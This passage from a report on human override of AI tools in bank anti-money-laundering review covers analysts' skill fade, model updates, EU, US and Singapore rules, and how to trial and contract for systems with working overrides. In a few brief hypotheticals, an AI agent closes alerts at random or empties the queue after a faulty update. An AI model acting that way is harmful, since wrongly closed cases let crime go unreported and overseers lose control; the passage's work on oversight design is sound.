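Analysts need regular work without AI to keep their skill. The drop in detection among Polish colonoscopy doctors within three months suggests starting early. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their handling of the controls was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next. Alert review is almost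 entirely mental work, so skill at it may fade similarly, although neither study tested whether regular practice prevents the loss.

Reviewing one alert a day without AI would add about ten minutes to each analyst's work, if an unaided review takes 30 minutes and a careful one with AI takes 20. If the bank picks these alerts at random, it can also keep comparing AI-assisted work with unaided work. Without that comparison, it would have only its original baseline, which will become outdated as customers and criminals change their habits.

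### After a model update

A decision to allow lighter review applies to one version of the AI, so the bank should reconsider it with each update. Before using a new version, the bank can run it on a fixed set of old alerts with known answers, including those the previous version got wrong, and compare the two versions case by case. Suppose each version makes 12 errors in 600 alerts, but only three errors are the same. The error rate is unchanged, but nine of the new version's errors are ones analysts have no experience of.

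The bank should tell analysts about the new errors, add examples to the seeded cases and return the affected types of alert to full review for a while. A minor update that produces nearly identical outputs needs only the test on old alerts. An update the vendor has to install at once, for instance to close a security hole, can go live before the test if people review every case until the test is finished.

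### When staff reject a good tool

All this attention to errors could make analysts distrust an AI that is better than they are. The best-known remedy, published by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), is to let people adjust the forecasts they are given. Participants predicted students' test scores and could base their pay on a statistical model's imperfect forecasts or on their own. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each one slightly. In a later experiment, letting participants change a forecast by up to two points worked about as well as letting them change it by up to ten.

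The effect has held up fairly well in similar experiments. Gubaydullina and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm*, confirmed it, but found that letting people influence the algorithm's inputs helped much less than letting them adjust its output. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) also mostly confirmed it.

These experiments measured whether people would use a model, not whether they caught its mistakes. Being free to override a tool does not always persuade people to use it. Zara's managers had that freedom and still often ignored their pricing tool. A small adjustment also makes more sense for a forecast than for an alert, which an analyst either closes or escalates. A bank could let analysts correct the AI's summary or risk rating without rejecting its whole recommendation, but an analyst who edited the summary of a wrongly closed alert would feel in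 control without fixing the mistake.

The results of shadow running may be more persuasive, because they come from the analysts' own alerts. A manager can show where the AI did better than the team and where it did worse, which is safer than quoting a single accuracy figure. Such a figure may have misled the doctors in the heart-sound experiment. Tools also fail for practical reasons, such as the extra steps the AI stethoscope created for British doctors, so the bank should fix problems like slow screens before it blames low use on prejudice against AI.

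### Is the delay worth it?

Reviewing every case during a staged introduction reduces the time saved but doesn't have to cancel it. If a case takes 20 minutes with careful review instead of 30, the bank still saves a third of the time, though the vendor may have promised two thirds. Critics can also argue that the early stages keep a useful tool from people who need it.

The delay is a real drawback when the AI is good. Doctronic's service is meant to help people who have trouble seeing a doctor, yet the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 renewal requests it received from January to September, Nonalgorithmic reports. After about three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet, according to an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.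 This cautious schedule also delayed evidence that could have justified moving faster. However, Nonalgorithmic also reports 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

A bank can estimate whether shadow running is worth the wait. Suppose analysts alone miss 100 cases a month, a good AI with full review would reduce this to 40, and a bad one would raise it to 160. If the AI is good, three months of shadow running means 180 more missed cases than going live at once. If it is bad and the bank takes two years to notice, going live at once would lead to 1,440 more missed cases. Shadow running therefore reduces expected missed cases if the chance that the AI is bad is more than about one in nine. A bank that measures its reviewers' results every month would notice a bad AI much sooner, so it would have less reason to wait.

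Some stages can be shortened or skipped. A bank with thousands of old alerts and checked decisions for them can test the AI on those in a few days instead of running it on live cases for months, provided the AI can't see the old decisions and the alerts resemble current ones. An AI that only collects documents needs no shadow running if analysts still make every decision, though someone should check what it leaves out. Errors that are noticed quickly and do little damage, such as requesting a document the bank already has, don't justify full review either.

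A large backlog is a harder case. If alerts wait for months, the realistic alternative to AI is that nobody reads them, so even a weak tool may help. The bank could let the AI sort the queue straight away, with the most suspicious alerts first, while analysts continue to make the decisions. It should not use the backlog as a reason to let the AI close alerts without review, because the queue would shrink whether or not the closures were correct.

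## What do laws and supervisors require of human override?

The main rules in the European Union, the United States and Singapore seldom require a human override for an individual money-laundering alert, and none sets a minimum catch rate. The EU has the most detailed list of what an overseer must be able to do, but most tools for reviewing alerts probably fall outside it. American regulators used to tell banks to analyse overrides, but in April 2026 they replaced that guidance with a text that doesn't mention overrides. Singapore's guidelines cover every kind of AI in finance, but the part on human oversight probably won't apply until October 2028. A bank that introduces AI in stages must therefore set most of its own limits.

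### The European Union's list of abilities

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing. Article 14 requires the provider (the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable those people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column applies them to the house painter's alert, although the tool that handles it probably isn't high-risk.

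| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | The analyst knows that the AI matches amounts well but often fails to compare names |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | The analyst knows that a confident "dismiss" makes people less likely to open the contract |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The analyst knows what the confidence score measures |
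| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The analyst escalates the alert |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | A manager halts an agent that has started closing alerts at random |

Item (d) is the human override. Items (d) and (e) are separate, so a product with only a stop button doesn't satisfy the list where people need to correct individual outputs.

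Items (a) to (c) concern what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and items (d) and (e) causal power. The list barely covers self-control or fitting intentions. A provider could build a system that meets all five items and sell it to a bank that gives its analysts only two minutes per alert.

Item (b) has the weakest experimental support, since clinicians still followed wrong advice after warnings and training. A provider would probably achieve more by showing the buyer's name next to the payer's than by reminding analysts about automation bias.

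The list also does not require a person to look at every output. Article 14 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use, so a provider could argue that checking a sample is enough for some outputs. The rule is stricter for systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. At least two competent people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. This sets r in the catch-rate chain at 1, whereas the general list leaves r open.

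### Duties of the organisation that uses the system

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Authority is the most useful requirement for overrides. The local managers in Poland who prohibited changes to the algorithm's categories denied their advisers that authority. The requirement for "support" is vaguer. It could reasonably include enough time to read the documents, but the Act sets no minimum, and a bank can't be sure how a regulator would interpret it.

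Deployers also have to monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for compliance work, since a wrongly closed alert may come to light years later through a subpoena. A bank that wants to know what the analyst saw should keep the logs longer, as far as data protection law allows.

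Breaches of these duties can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

None of this applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Stand-alone systems are those that are high-risk because of their use, rather than because they are part of a regulated product such as a lift.

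The law firm Cobalt points out that systems already on the market by the new date fall under the requirements only if their design changes substantially afterwards, and that the regulation doesn't define a substantial change. A bank that installs a tool for monitoring its staff in November 2027 may never have to meet Articles 14 and 26 for that tool unless the vendor redesigns it. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model would count as a substantial change, even though the new model may make quite different mistakes.

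The Omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. According to Cobalt, companies no longer have to guarantee a certain level of knowledge about AI, but only take reasonable measures to promote it. People who oversee a high-risk system still need training for it, because Article 26 imposes that duty separately.

### Which compliance tools are high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. Most everyday compliance tools aren't on it. The classification below is an interpretation of the Act's text that courts have not yet tested.

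| Tool | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a bank's money-laundering alerts | No | Annex III has no entry for it |
| Screening customers against sanctions lists | No | Annex III has no entry for it |
| Checking companies that want to become suppliers | No | Annex III has no entry for it |
| Detecting card fraud | No | It doesn't assess creditworthiness, and the credit entry excludes fraud detection |
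| Matching a new customer's face to their passport | No | The biometric entry excludes checks that only confirm a claimed identity |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Searching employees' messages for signs of insider dealing | Yes, in most cases | Annex III lists monitoring people's behaviour at work |

The exception for fraud detection applies only to the entry on creditworthiness. A fraud tool that monitors employees would still be high-risk under the entry on work. The exception doesn't mention money laundering, but a tool that only reviews laundering alerts falls outside the creditworthiness entry anyway, because it doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness. If a bank used the same tool's risk score in its loan decisions, the tool could come under that entry, and the exception would be unlikely to apply because the bank would not be using the score to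 detect fraud.

The Act mentions anti-money-laundering work in recital 59, part of the introductory text that explains the law's aims and isn't binding by itself. Under this recital, AI used by financial intelligence units, the public bodies that receive banks' reports, should not count as high-risk law-enforcement AI when the units analyse information as an administrative task under anti-money-laundering law. The recital doesn't cover banks. A bank's AI would fall under the law-enforcement entry if the bank used it on behalf of the police, but a bank that reviews alerts is probably not doing so, because it is fulfilling its own legal duty.

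The requirements are uneven. A tool that searches staff emails for bribery probably has to come with an override, but an agent that freezes customers' accounts probably doesn't, even though a freeze can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

#### Can a reviewer keep a tool off the list?

A high-risk tool remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, according to draft guidelines the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement can't change a system's purpose and so doesn't affect its classification. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't be a reason to exempt them.

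The Act exempts some systems that carry out only a preparatory task, but the draft interprets this narrowly. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that pointing a person to relevant data could be preparatory, while a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role". A tool that collects a trader's messages about one share might therefore qualify, but one that recommends a disciplinary investigation would not. Even the first tool would lose the exemption if it profiled the trader, because the Act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

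Vendors can't easily avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. Arthur Cox reports that the draft treats connected systems, including cooperating agents, as a single system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual.

A vendor's brochure can also affect whether a system is high-risk. According to Mayer Brown, a system that the provider presents as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, counts as intended for those uses. A general assistant sold for "all compliance tasks" could therefore be high-risk because it could monitor employees, even at a bank that only uses it to read sanctions alerts. The Commission may still revise the draft, but a buyer can already ask which uses the vendor's documents exclude.

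### Decisions about customers under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to compliance tools whether or not they are high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing a customer's account because of an AI's risk score could well be such a decision.

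The right has three exceptions. A company may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. According to a recital, the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions include preventing fraud and tax evasion.

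A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who approves everything. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This requirement is close to the definition of a human override, and an analyst who can only comment on an agent's decisions wouldn't meet the requirement.

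#### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA for details of the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a rough outline of the method. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with that person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court reasoned that a narrower interpretation would leave a gap in people's protection, because the bank usually can't explain the score and the company that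 can explain it would claim not to have decided anything.

Vendors of compliance software are often in a similar position. Suppose a vendor calculates a money-laundering risk score for each customer, and a bank closes 98% of accounts with a score above 80. The vendor's score could count as the decision, even though someone at the bank signs each closure. The Court set no percentage, so it is unclear whether a score would count as the decision at 98%, or at a lower rate such as 90%.

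Staff may also agree with a score often because it is accurate. A bank can more easily show that its staff really decide if it has results from seeded test cases and records of which documents staff opened. This is an inference from the judgment, which dealt with credit scores and not with how to test reviewers.

#### Human intervention in the new anti-money-laundering rules

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies to most of the firms it covers from 10 July 2027, deals with AI more directly than the AI Act. Article 76 lets banks use automated processes and AI, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to change how closely the bank checks a customer. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, unless the decision concerns a report of suspicion.

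This requirement covers the decisions that affect customers most. It doesn't cover closing an alert, unless the bank also treats the closure as a decision to keep the customer. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover it either, since closing the house painter's alert doesn't harm the painter. European law thus gives customers some protection against needless escalations and their consequences, but does much less to help a bank catch a missed case.

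### What American regulators stopped asking for

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of using models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The detailed attachment contained a paragraph on overrides, which the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, later adopted almost unchanged. In the FDIC (2024) copy, banks "should evaluate the reasons for overrides and track and analyze override performance."

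That instruction was better than a demand for override rates would have been, because a rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right. The regulators mainly used overrides to learn about the model. They added that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, often means the model needs revision. The paragraph does not cover very low override rates.

According to the FDIC copy, people who use a model are also less likely to challenge it when its output benefits them. In alert review, a recommendation to close an alert spares the analyst a long investigation, so a bank should expect analysts to challenge wrong closures the least.

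On 17 April 2026 the three regulators withdrew this guidance. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, has no passage on overrides. The closest material is two references to "overlays" and other adjustments to a model's output, one under monitoring and one on the last page, under vendor products. An overlay differs from an analyst's rejection of a single recommendation because it typically changes many outputs in the same way, for example by raising every risk score for payments from one country.

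The new guidance is an even weaker source of duties, for three reasons. It is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve states that banks won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it. However, regulators can still act against breaches of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing fast.

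The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the older guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms.

#### A bank that buys a language-model tool

A single product for reviewing alerts may now fall partly inside the guidance and partly outside it. In the house painter's case, a fixed rule might raise the alert, a statistical model might score it, and a language model might recommend closing it. The guidance excludes simple fixed rules and generative AI, so it covers only the statistical model. The analyst, however, overrides the language model's recommendation, which the guidance doesn't cover.

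A bank has the same duty to report suspicious activity whichever tool it uses to review alerts. For tools outside the current guidance, the Federal Reserve expects a bank to determine the right controls through its own risk management. A bank can therefore copy the sentence on overrides from the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) into its own policy and apply it to the language model. If a vendor advertises that its product complies with SR 11-7, the bank should ask what the vendor tested, because SR 11-7 is no longer in force and a product can meet most of it without a usable override.

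The regulators' caution is defensible. Detailed rules written in early 2026 might have required a person to approve every output, and reviewers would then have signed many approvals while perhaps correcting few errors. But banks now have less guidance on overrides than they had for much simpler models. The OCC announced in April that the regulators planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, which would collect comments but impose no duties.

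### Singapore covers all AI, in two steps

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, they cover every form of AI, including generative AI and agents. They therefore cover language models, which American guidance leaves out.

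Financial institutions in Singapore should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the MAS guidelines on AI risk management from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Digital Policy Alert describes the first step as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the second as covering controls over the AI's life cycle and the capabilities an institution needs.

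Human oversight probably belongs to the second step. MAS's press release on its November 2025 consultation draft, carried by Mondo Visione, listed human oversight among the life-cycle controls, along with testing, monitoring and change management. If the final guidelines kept that arrangement, boards will have to answer for AI risks a year before their institutions need full controls on human oversight. A cautious board would want those controls earlier, because the risk of an alert-closing agent is hard to judge without knowing whether anyone corrects it.

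The draft also handled human involvement differently from the European Commission's. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026*, institutions would rate the importance of each AI use by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it. Reliance here means how much people are involved in or oversee the process. An agent that works alone would presumably be rated higher than one whose output a person checks, whereas in the EU having a reviewer does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

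Singapore's approach makes sense if the reviewer catches errors, but it could encourage rubber-stamping. Suppose a bank assigns one analyst to approve 500 closures in a seven-hour day, which leaves about 50 seconds for each. If the bank counts this as human involvement, the agent may get a lower rating and lighter controls, even though the analyst has no time to open a contract. A bank can prevent this by lowering the rating only when the reviewer catches errors planted in tests.

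MAS holds financial institutions accountable for AI that others develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). In the draft guidelines, MAS expected careful checks before purchase, protections in the contract, contingency plans and continued supervision, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore*. If a vendor's agent wrongly closes an alert and the bank's staff have no way to reopen it, the bank can't use the vendor's design as an excuse.

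The guidelines are supervisory expectations, and MAS lets institutions adapt them to the nature and scale of their AI use. Tan reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on whether agents need more guidance. Until then, banks can use the SAFR framework's design for holding an agent's actions.

### Supervisors who doubt the human in the loop

Some supervisors doubt that a human in the loop is the right control. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more.

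The experiments on reviewers support this doubt, as does the decline in review at the software company that doubled its output. The doubt will become more pressing as each person supervises more agents.

However, accountability works best when mistakes come to light, and an executive may be fully accountable for wrongly closed cases without ever hearing about one. Someone still has to find the errors, and someone needs the power to reopen the cases.

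Making a named executive accountable could still improve overrides if the executive had to report the team's catch rate and the results of blind re-examination to the board. An executive who had to explain a catch rate of 10% would have a reason to pay for more analysts or to take closures away from the agent. If accountability instead moves down to the analyst who clicked "accept", the bank can blame someone for each missed case but is no more likely to prevent the next one.

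## How should the override be weighed when buying a system?

A buyer should first rule out any system without a working override, then compare the rest by how many errors remain after the buyer's own staff have reviewed the output. The buyer can't leave these checks to the vendor. CNA reports that Singapore's financial institutions are accountable for AI that other firms supply, and the Federal Reserve treats validating vendor models as sound practice even when a bank can't see their code.

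### Conditions that nothing else can make up for

Buyers often give each quality of a system a weight and add up the points. Suppose a bank gives the override 20% of the points. One system scores 95 out of 100 on everything else but zero on the override, because nobody can change any of its closures. It gets 76 points and beats a system that scores 70 throughout, so the bank buys an AI whose mistakes its staff can't correct.

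Three conditions should therefore stay outside the scoring. A system that fails any of them is out, however accurate or cheap it is:

- Reviewers can change a single decision. A stop control or a comment box isn't enough.
- An override reaches every downstream system that acts on the AI's output.
- The bank can obtain the logs in a format it can search without the vendor's help.

The third condition is the most debatable, because a bank without logs can still reopen a case, though it can't easily find similar ones. If the AI misread the names of foreign companies for three weeks, logs let the bank find every closure that depended on such a name. Without them, staff would have to reread all the closures from those three weeks or leave them unreviewed.

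A bank can check all three conditions on a test copy of the system before it spends money on a longer trial. If something is missing, the bank can accept a vendor's promise to add it later, as long as the contract and the payments start only after the new function passes the same check.

Everything else is a matter of degree, and the bank can measure most of it: the catch rate, the false-override rate, the review time, and the delay before an override takes effect. A feature such as showing documents side by side shouldn't earn separate points, because if it helps reviewers, the catch rate will already be higher.

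### Why a demonstration proves little

Gurtu (2026), in *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie*, argues that most vendors who promise a human in the loop supply a dashboard that someone could check in theory, attached to a system too fast for anyone to follow. Gurtu advises buyers to ask vendors to override the AI mid-action in a live demonstration, and predicts that most will fail. Gurtu is the chief executive of an AI vendor, and so has an interest in this argument, and gives no figures for it, but the test takes a buyer almost no effort.

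Passing the vendor's demonstration shows only that the control works and an override can take effect in time (e in the chain r × d × a × e). The vendor's employee knows which case is wrong, has no queue waiting and wants to press the button. The demonstration therefore doesn't test whether a tired analyst with 40 other alerts would notice the error (d) or act on it (a).

References from other customers have a similar weakness. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that a system's output doesn't show whether reviewers are able to override it. An approved closure looks the same whether or not the reviewer opened the contract. Outsiders can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, considers this a poor proxy for the ability to override. Bauer also argues that this ability fades precisely when the AI is good, so a satisfied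 customer with an accurate AI may have reviewers who have stopped finding errors, and won't know unless it has tested them.

### A trial with the buyer's own staff

A trial has to measure how often each AI is wrong on the bank's alerts and how many of those errors the bank's analysts catch. To find the AI's errors, the bank runs the same past alerts through each system and compares the results with answers it has checked by blind re-examination. Vendors shouldn't see these alerts beforehand, because they could tune their systems to them. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), tells US federal agencies to evaluate AI on data that the vendor can't access and that closely resembles the data in real use.

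To measure the catch rate, the bank should test analysts on each system's own errors. One AI may confuse names while another overlooks old transactions, and a common set of invented errors would hide that difference. If an AI is wrong on 1% of closures, the bank has to run about 9,300 old closures through it to find 93 errors, enough to measure the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. A bank without that many checked alerts can add seeded test cases modelled on the errors it has found.

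The participants should be the people who will use the system, including the newest analysts and the sceptics. Half start with one system and half with the other, then they swap and work on fresh cases, so that differences between people don't decide the result.

"Normal workload" should mean the workload the business case assumes. If the bank plans to have four analysts do the work of ten, a trial at today's pace doesn't test the workload those four will have after the purchase. The trial should also include some days with a longer queue than usual.

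If errors make up 5% of the alerts, the trial needs 1,860 alerts per system to include 93 errors. Ten analysts who each review 20 alerts a day would take just over nine working days per system, or almost four weeks for two. Many banks can't spare the whole team for that long. With half the team, the same four weeks would yield about 47 errors per system and a margin of about 14 points. That margin is small enough to distinguish a catch rate of 20% from one of 70%, but not 65% from 70%.

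As with seeded cases, the results will probably be somewhat better than in normal use, because analysts know they are in a trial and see more errors than usual.

### Two systems at the same price

The figures in this comparison are illustrative. Systems A and B cost the same, and each recommends 10,000 closures a month. A is wrong on 100 of them and B on 200. A gives reviewers a fluent summary, and they catch 20% of its errors. B puts the source documents next to each claim, and reviewers catch 70% of its errors.

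A missed case costs the bank $5,000 and a needless escalation costs $100. Reviewers wrongly reject 1% of A's correct closures and 3% of B's. They spend two minutes on each closure with A and five with B, and their time costs $60 an hour. The last two columns show the same systems in a team new to AI, where the catch rate falls to 10% for A and 40% for B. For simplicity, the other costs stay the same.

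| | A, practised team | B, practised team | A, new team | B, new team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong closures | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 20% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Missed cases | 80 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Cost of missed cases | $400,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 | $600,000 |
| Cost of false overrides | $9,900 | $29,400 | $9,900 | $29,400 |
| Cost of review time | $20,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
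| Total per month | $429,900 | $379,400 | $479,900 | $679,400 |

With the practised team, B is better by $50,500 a month, although its AI makes twice as many mistakes as A's. With the new team, A is better by $199,500 a month. Weak reviewers affect B's results more because B depends on reviewers to catch more mistakes. When the catch rates fall, 60 more errors get through with B and only ten more with A.

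The value of an override therefore depends on how well the buyer's own staff can use it, so the same product can be the better choice for one bank but not for another. The override also deserves more weight when the AI makes more errors. Raising the catch rate by ten percentage points saves $50,000 a month with A and $100,000 with B. A fixed percentage in a scoring sheet cannot reflect these differences.

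For B to match A's total in the practised team, reviewers have to catch about 65% of B's errors. They caught 70% of the 93 errors in the trial, but that figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the bank couldn't be sure that B is cheaper. It could be much surer that the new team shouldn't choose B, because reviewers there caught only 40% and would need to catch about 60% for B to match A.

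A short contract for A, with a second trial when the team has more experience, would be cheaper than buying B early and waiting for the team to improve. With B, a team loses as much in each month at the new team's level as it later gains in about four months at the practised level. If the team needed six months to reach the practised level and then jumped straight to it, B would take almost two more years to make up the loss.

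### What if a missed case doesn't cost $5,000?

Nobody knows what a missed case costs. It can lead to a fine, an expensive review of old files, or no consequence the bank ever hears about, and much of the harm falls on victims of the crime that produced the money. The bank should therefore repeat the calculation with other values for that cost and see whether a different system comes out ahead.

| Cost of a missed case | Cheaper for the practised team | Cheaper for the new team |
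|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | A, by $29,500 | A, by $79,500 |
| $5,000 | B, by $50,500 | A, by $199,500 |
| $20,000 | B, by $350,500 | A, by $649,500 |

For the practised team, the cheaper system depends on whether a missed case costs more or less than $2,475, so the bank only needs to estimate that cost closely enough to tell. The new team doesn't need the estimate, because B leads to more missed cases and costs more to run, which makes A cheaper whatever a missed case costs.

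### Does this favour weaker AI?

A scoring sheet that awards points for override features or a high catch rate could lead a bank to buy a weaker AI, since an AI with many obvious errors gives reviewers plenty to catch. This is less likely if the bank counts the errors that remain after review. Suppose a system C is wrong on only 50 closures a month, and reviewers catch none of them. C would lead to 50 missed cases, fewer than A or B, and would cost $250,000 a month even if the bank stopped reviewing its closures.

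A more accurate AI may well have a lower catch rate, because its remaining errors are rarer and harder to see. Buyers shouldn't treat the lower rate as a fault in the system.

C still has to meet the three conditions, because its figure of 50 errors comes from one trial of one version. If an update raised that figure to 300 and reviewers still caught none, the bank would miss 300 cases a month until it found the problem by checking a random sample. It would then need the logs to find the affected closures and a working override to reopen them.

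### What belongs in the contract

The trial covers only the system the bank tested, so the contract has to protect the bank when that system changes. A public example is the AI contract clause that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, issued ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends the clause's structure to private buyers because it combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and testing by the buyer.

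Notice of a change helps little if the bank can't try the new version before the old one is withdrawn. Under the first draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), vendors were to make reasonable efforts to provide both versions side by side for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. A bank can rerun its old alerts in either period, but testing its reviewers takes longer. If 30 days are just enough for 93 seeded cases, 15 days allow about 46, and the margin of error grows from ten percentage points to about 14. The contract should therefore give the bank 30 days for any change that alters recommendations, whatever the vendor calls it.

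The right to retest should cover the reviewers as well as the AI. GSA's draft let the government run its own benchmarks on the live system at any time and keep them secret. Automated benchmarks like these measure the AI's errors. To measure how often reviewers catch those errors, the bank also needs permission to place wrong recommendations in the queue, and software that allows it.

The contract should state that the bank owns the logs, that they include what the reviewer saw, and that the bank can export them at any time. It should also fix the price of an export. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the US government, commented on a later version of the clause. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objects that vendors shouldn't have to provide non-standard exports for free. That is a fair point, and agreeing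 on a price before signing avoids an argument when the bank urgently needs the data.

The bank should set a maximum time for stopping the agent, such as one minute from the bank's instruction to the agent's last closure. After a faulty update, an agent might close everything waiting in the queue within minutes. A slow stop may look harmless if the bank considers only the agent's average rate, which is about 14 closures an hour for an agent that handles 10,000 a month. The bank should test the stop with a full queue and require the vendor to supply a list of everything the agent closed since the fault began.

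The bank must also be able to afford to switch the system off. Under a contract with a minimum spend, it pays for the system even when it is off, which gives managers a reason to leave it running. The Office of Management and Budget lists the absence of minimum spending requirements among the vendor practices that agencies can look for, though its main aim is to encourage competition.

Finally, the bank needs a way to work without the AI. Analysts should be able to open the queue, the customer files and the escalation form when the AI is off. Turning the AI off for a day during the trial would show whether they can. The contract can also require the vendor to restore the previous version if a new one performs badly, as M-25-22 encourages agencies to do.

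#### Why a promise to pay is no substitute

A vendor could offer to pay for missed cases instead of accepting such duties. In Bauer's model, a promise of this kind can show that human backup is real, but the payment has to exceed the loss, because some failures never come to light:

payment needed ≥ loss / probability that someone establishes the failure

If only one missed case in ten is discovered, the vendor would have to promise $50,000 for each $5,000 loss. Bauer expects American courts to enforce no more than compensation for the loss itself. The vendor would also be paying for failures by the bank's reviewers, whose workload it doesn't control. For the same reason, a contract shouldn't make the vendor guarantee a catch rate. Duties the vendor can carry out itself, such as delivering logs within a day, are easier to check and enforce.

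### Terms that small vendors can't promise

Strict terms may shut out small vendors. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement explains that most government contractors in this market use language models that other companies own and run. Contractors can't negotiate those companies' standard terms or make them announce changes, and often learn of a new version only if the companies publish release notes.

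The association represents sellers, but its argument is plausible. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had complaints, about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the clause's "unbiased AI principles". Those provisions have little to do with overrides, so a bank can leave them out and avoid some of the resistance.

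The bank should separate what a vendor controls from what it doesn't. Even a small vendor builds its own review screen, case records and stop control, so the three minimum conditions are fair to vendors of all sizes. For changes to a model supplied by another company, the bank could accept the association's proposal that vendors report what they know or can reasonably find out.

To cover the gap, the bank can run the same 200 old alerts through the system every week. An update that changes 3% of recommendations would almost certainly alter at least one of the 200. An update that changes 0.5% would have about a 37% chance of altering none. Language models can give slightly different answers to the same question, so the bank first has to measure how much the results normally vary. If the variation suddenly grows, analysts return to reviewing every case until the bank knows why. This gives less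 protection than advance notice, because the bank discovers the change only after it happens.

Zava warns private buyers not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A small bank that can't get 30 days' notice of a model change can still insist on a short contract and the right to leave after the change.

### What procurement standards say about oversight

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) describe the override most explicitly among the published models. They require the supplier to provide the abilities listed in the AI Act, including the power to override an output. The supplier must test the system before delivery against preset metrics and thresholds, in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year or after a substantial modification.

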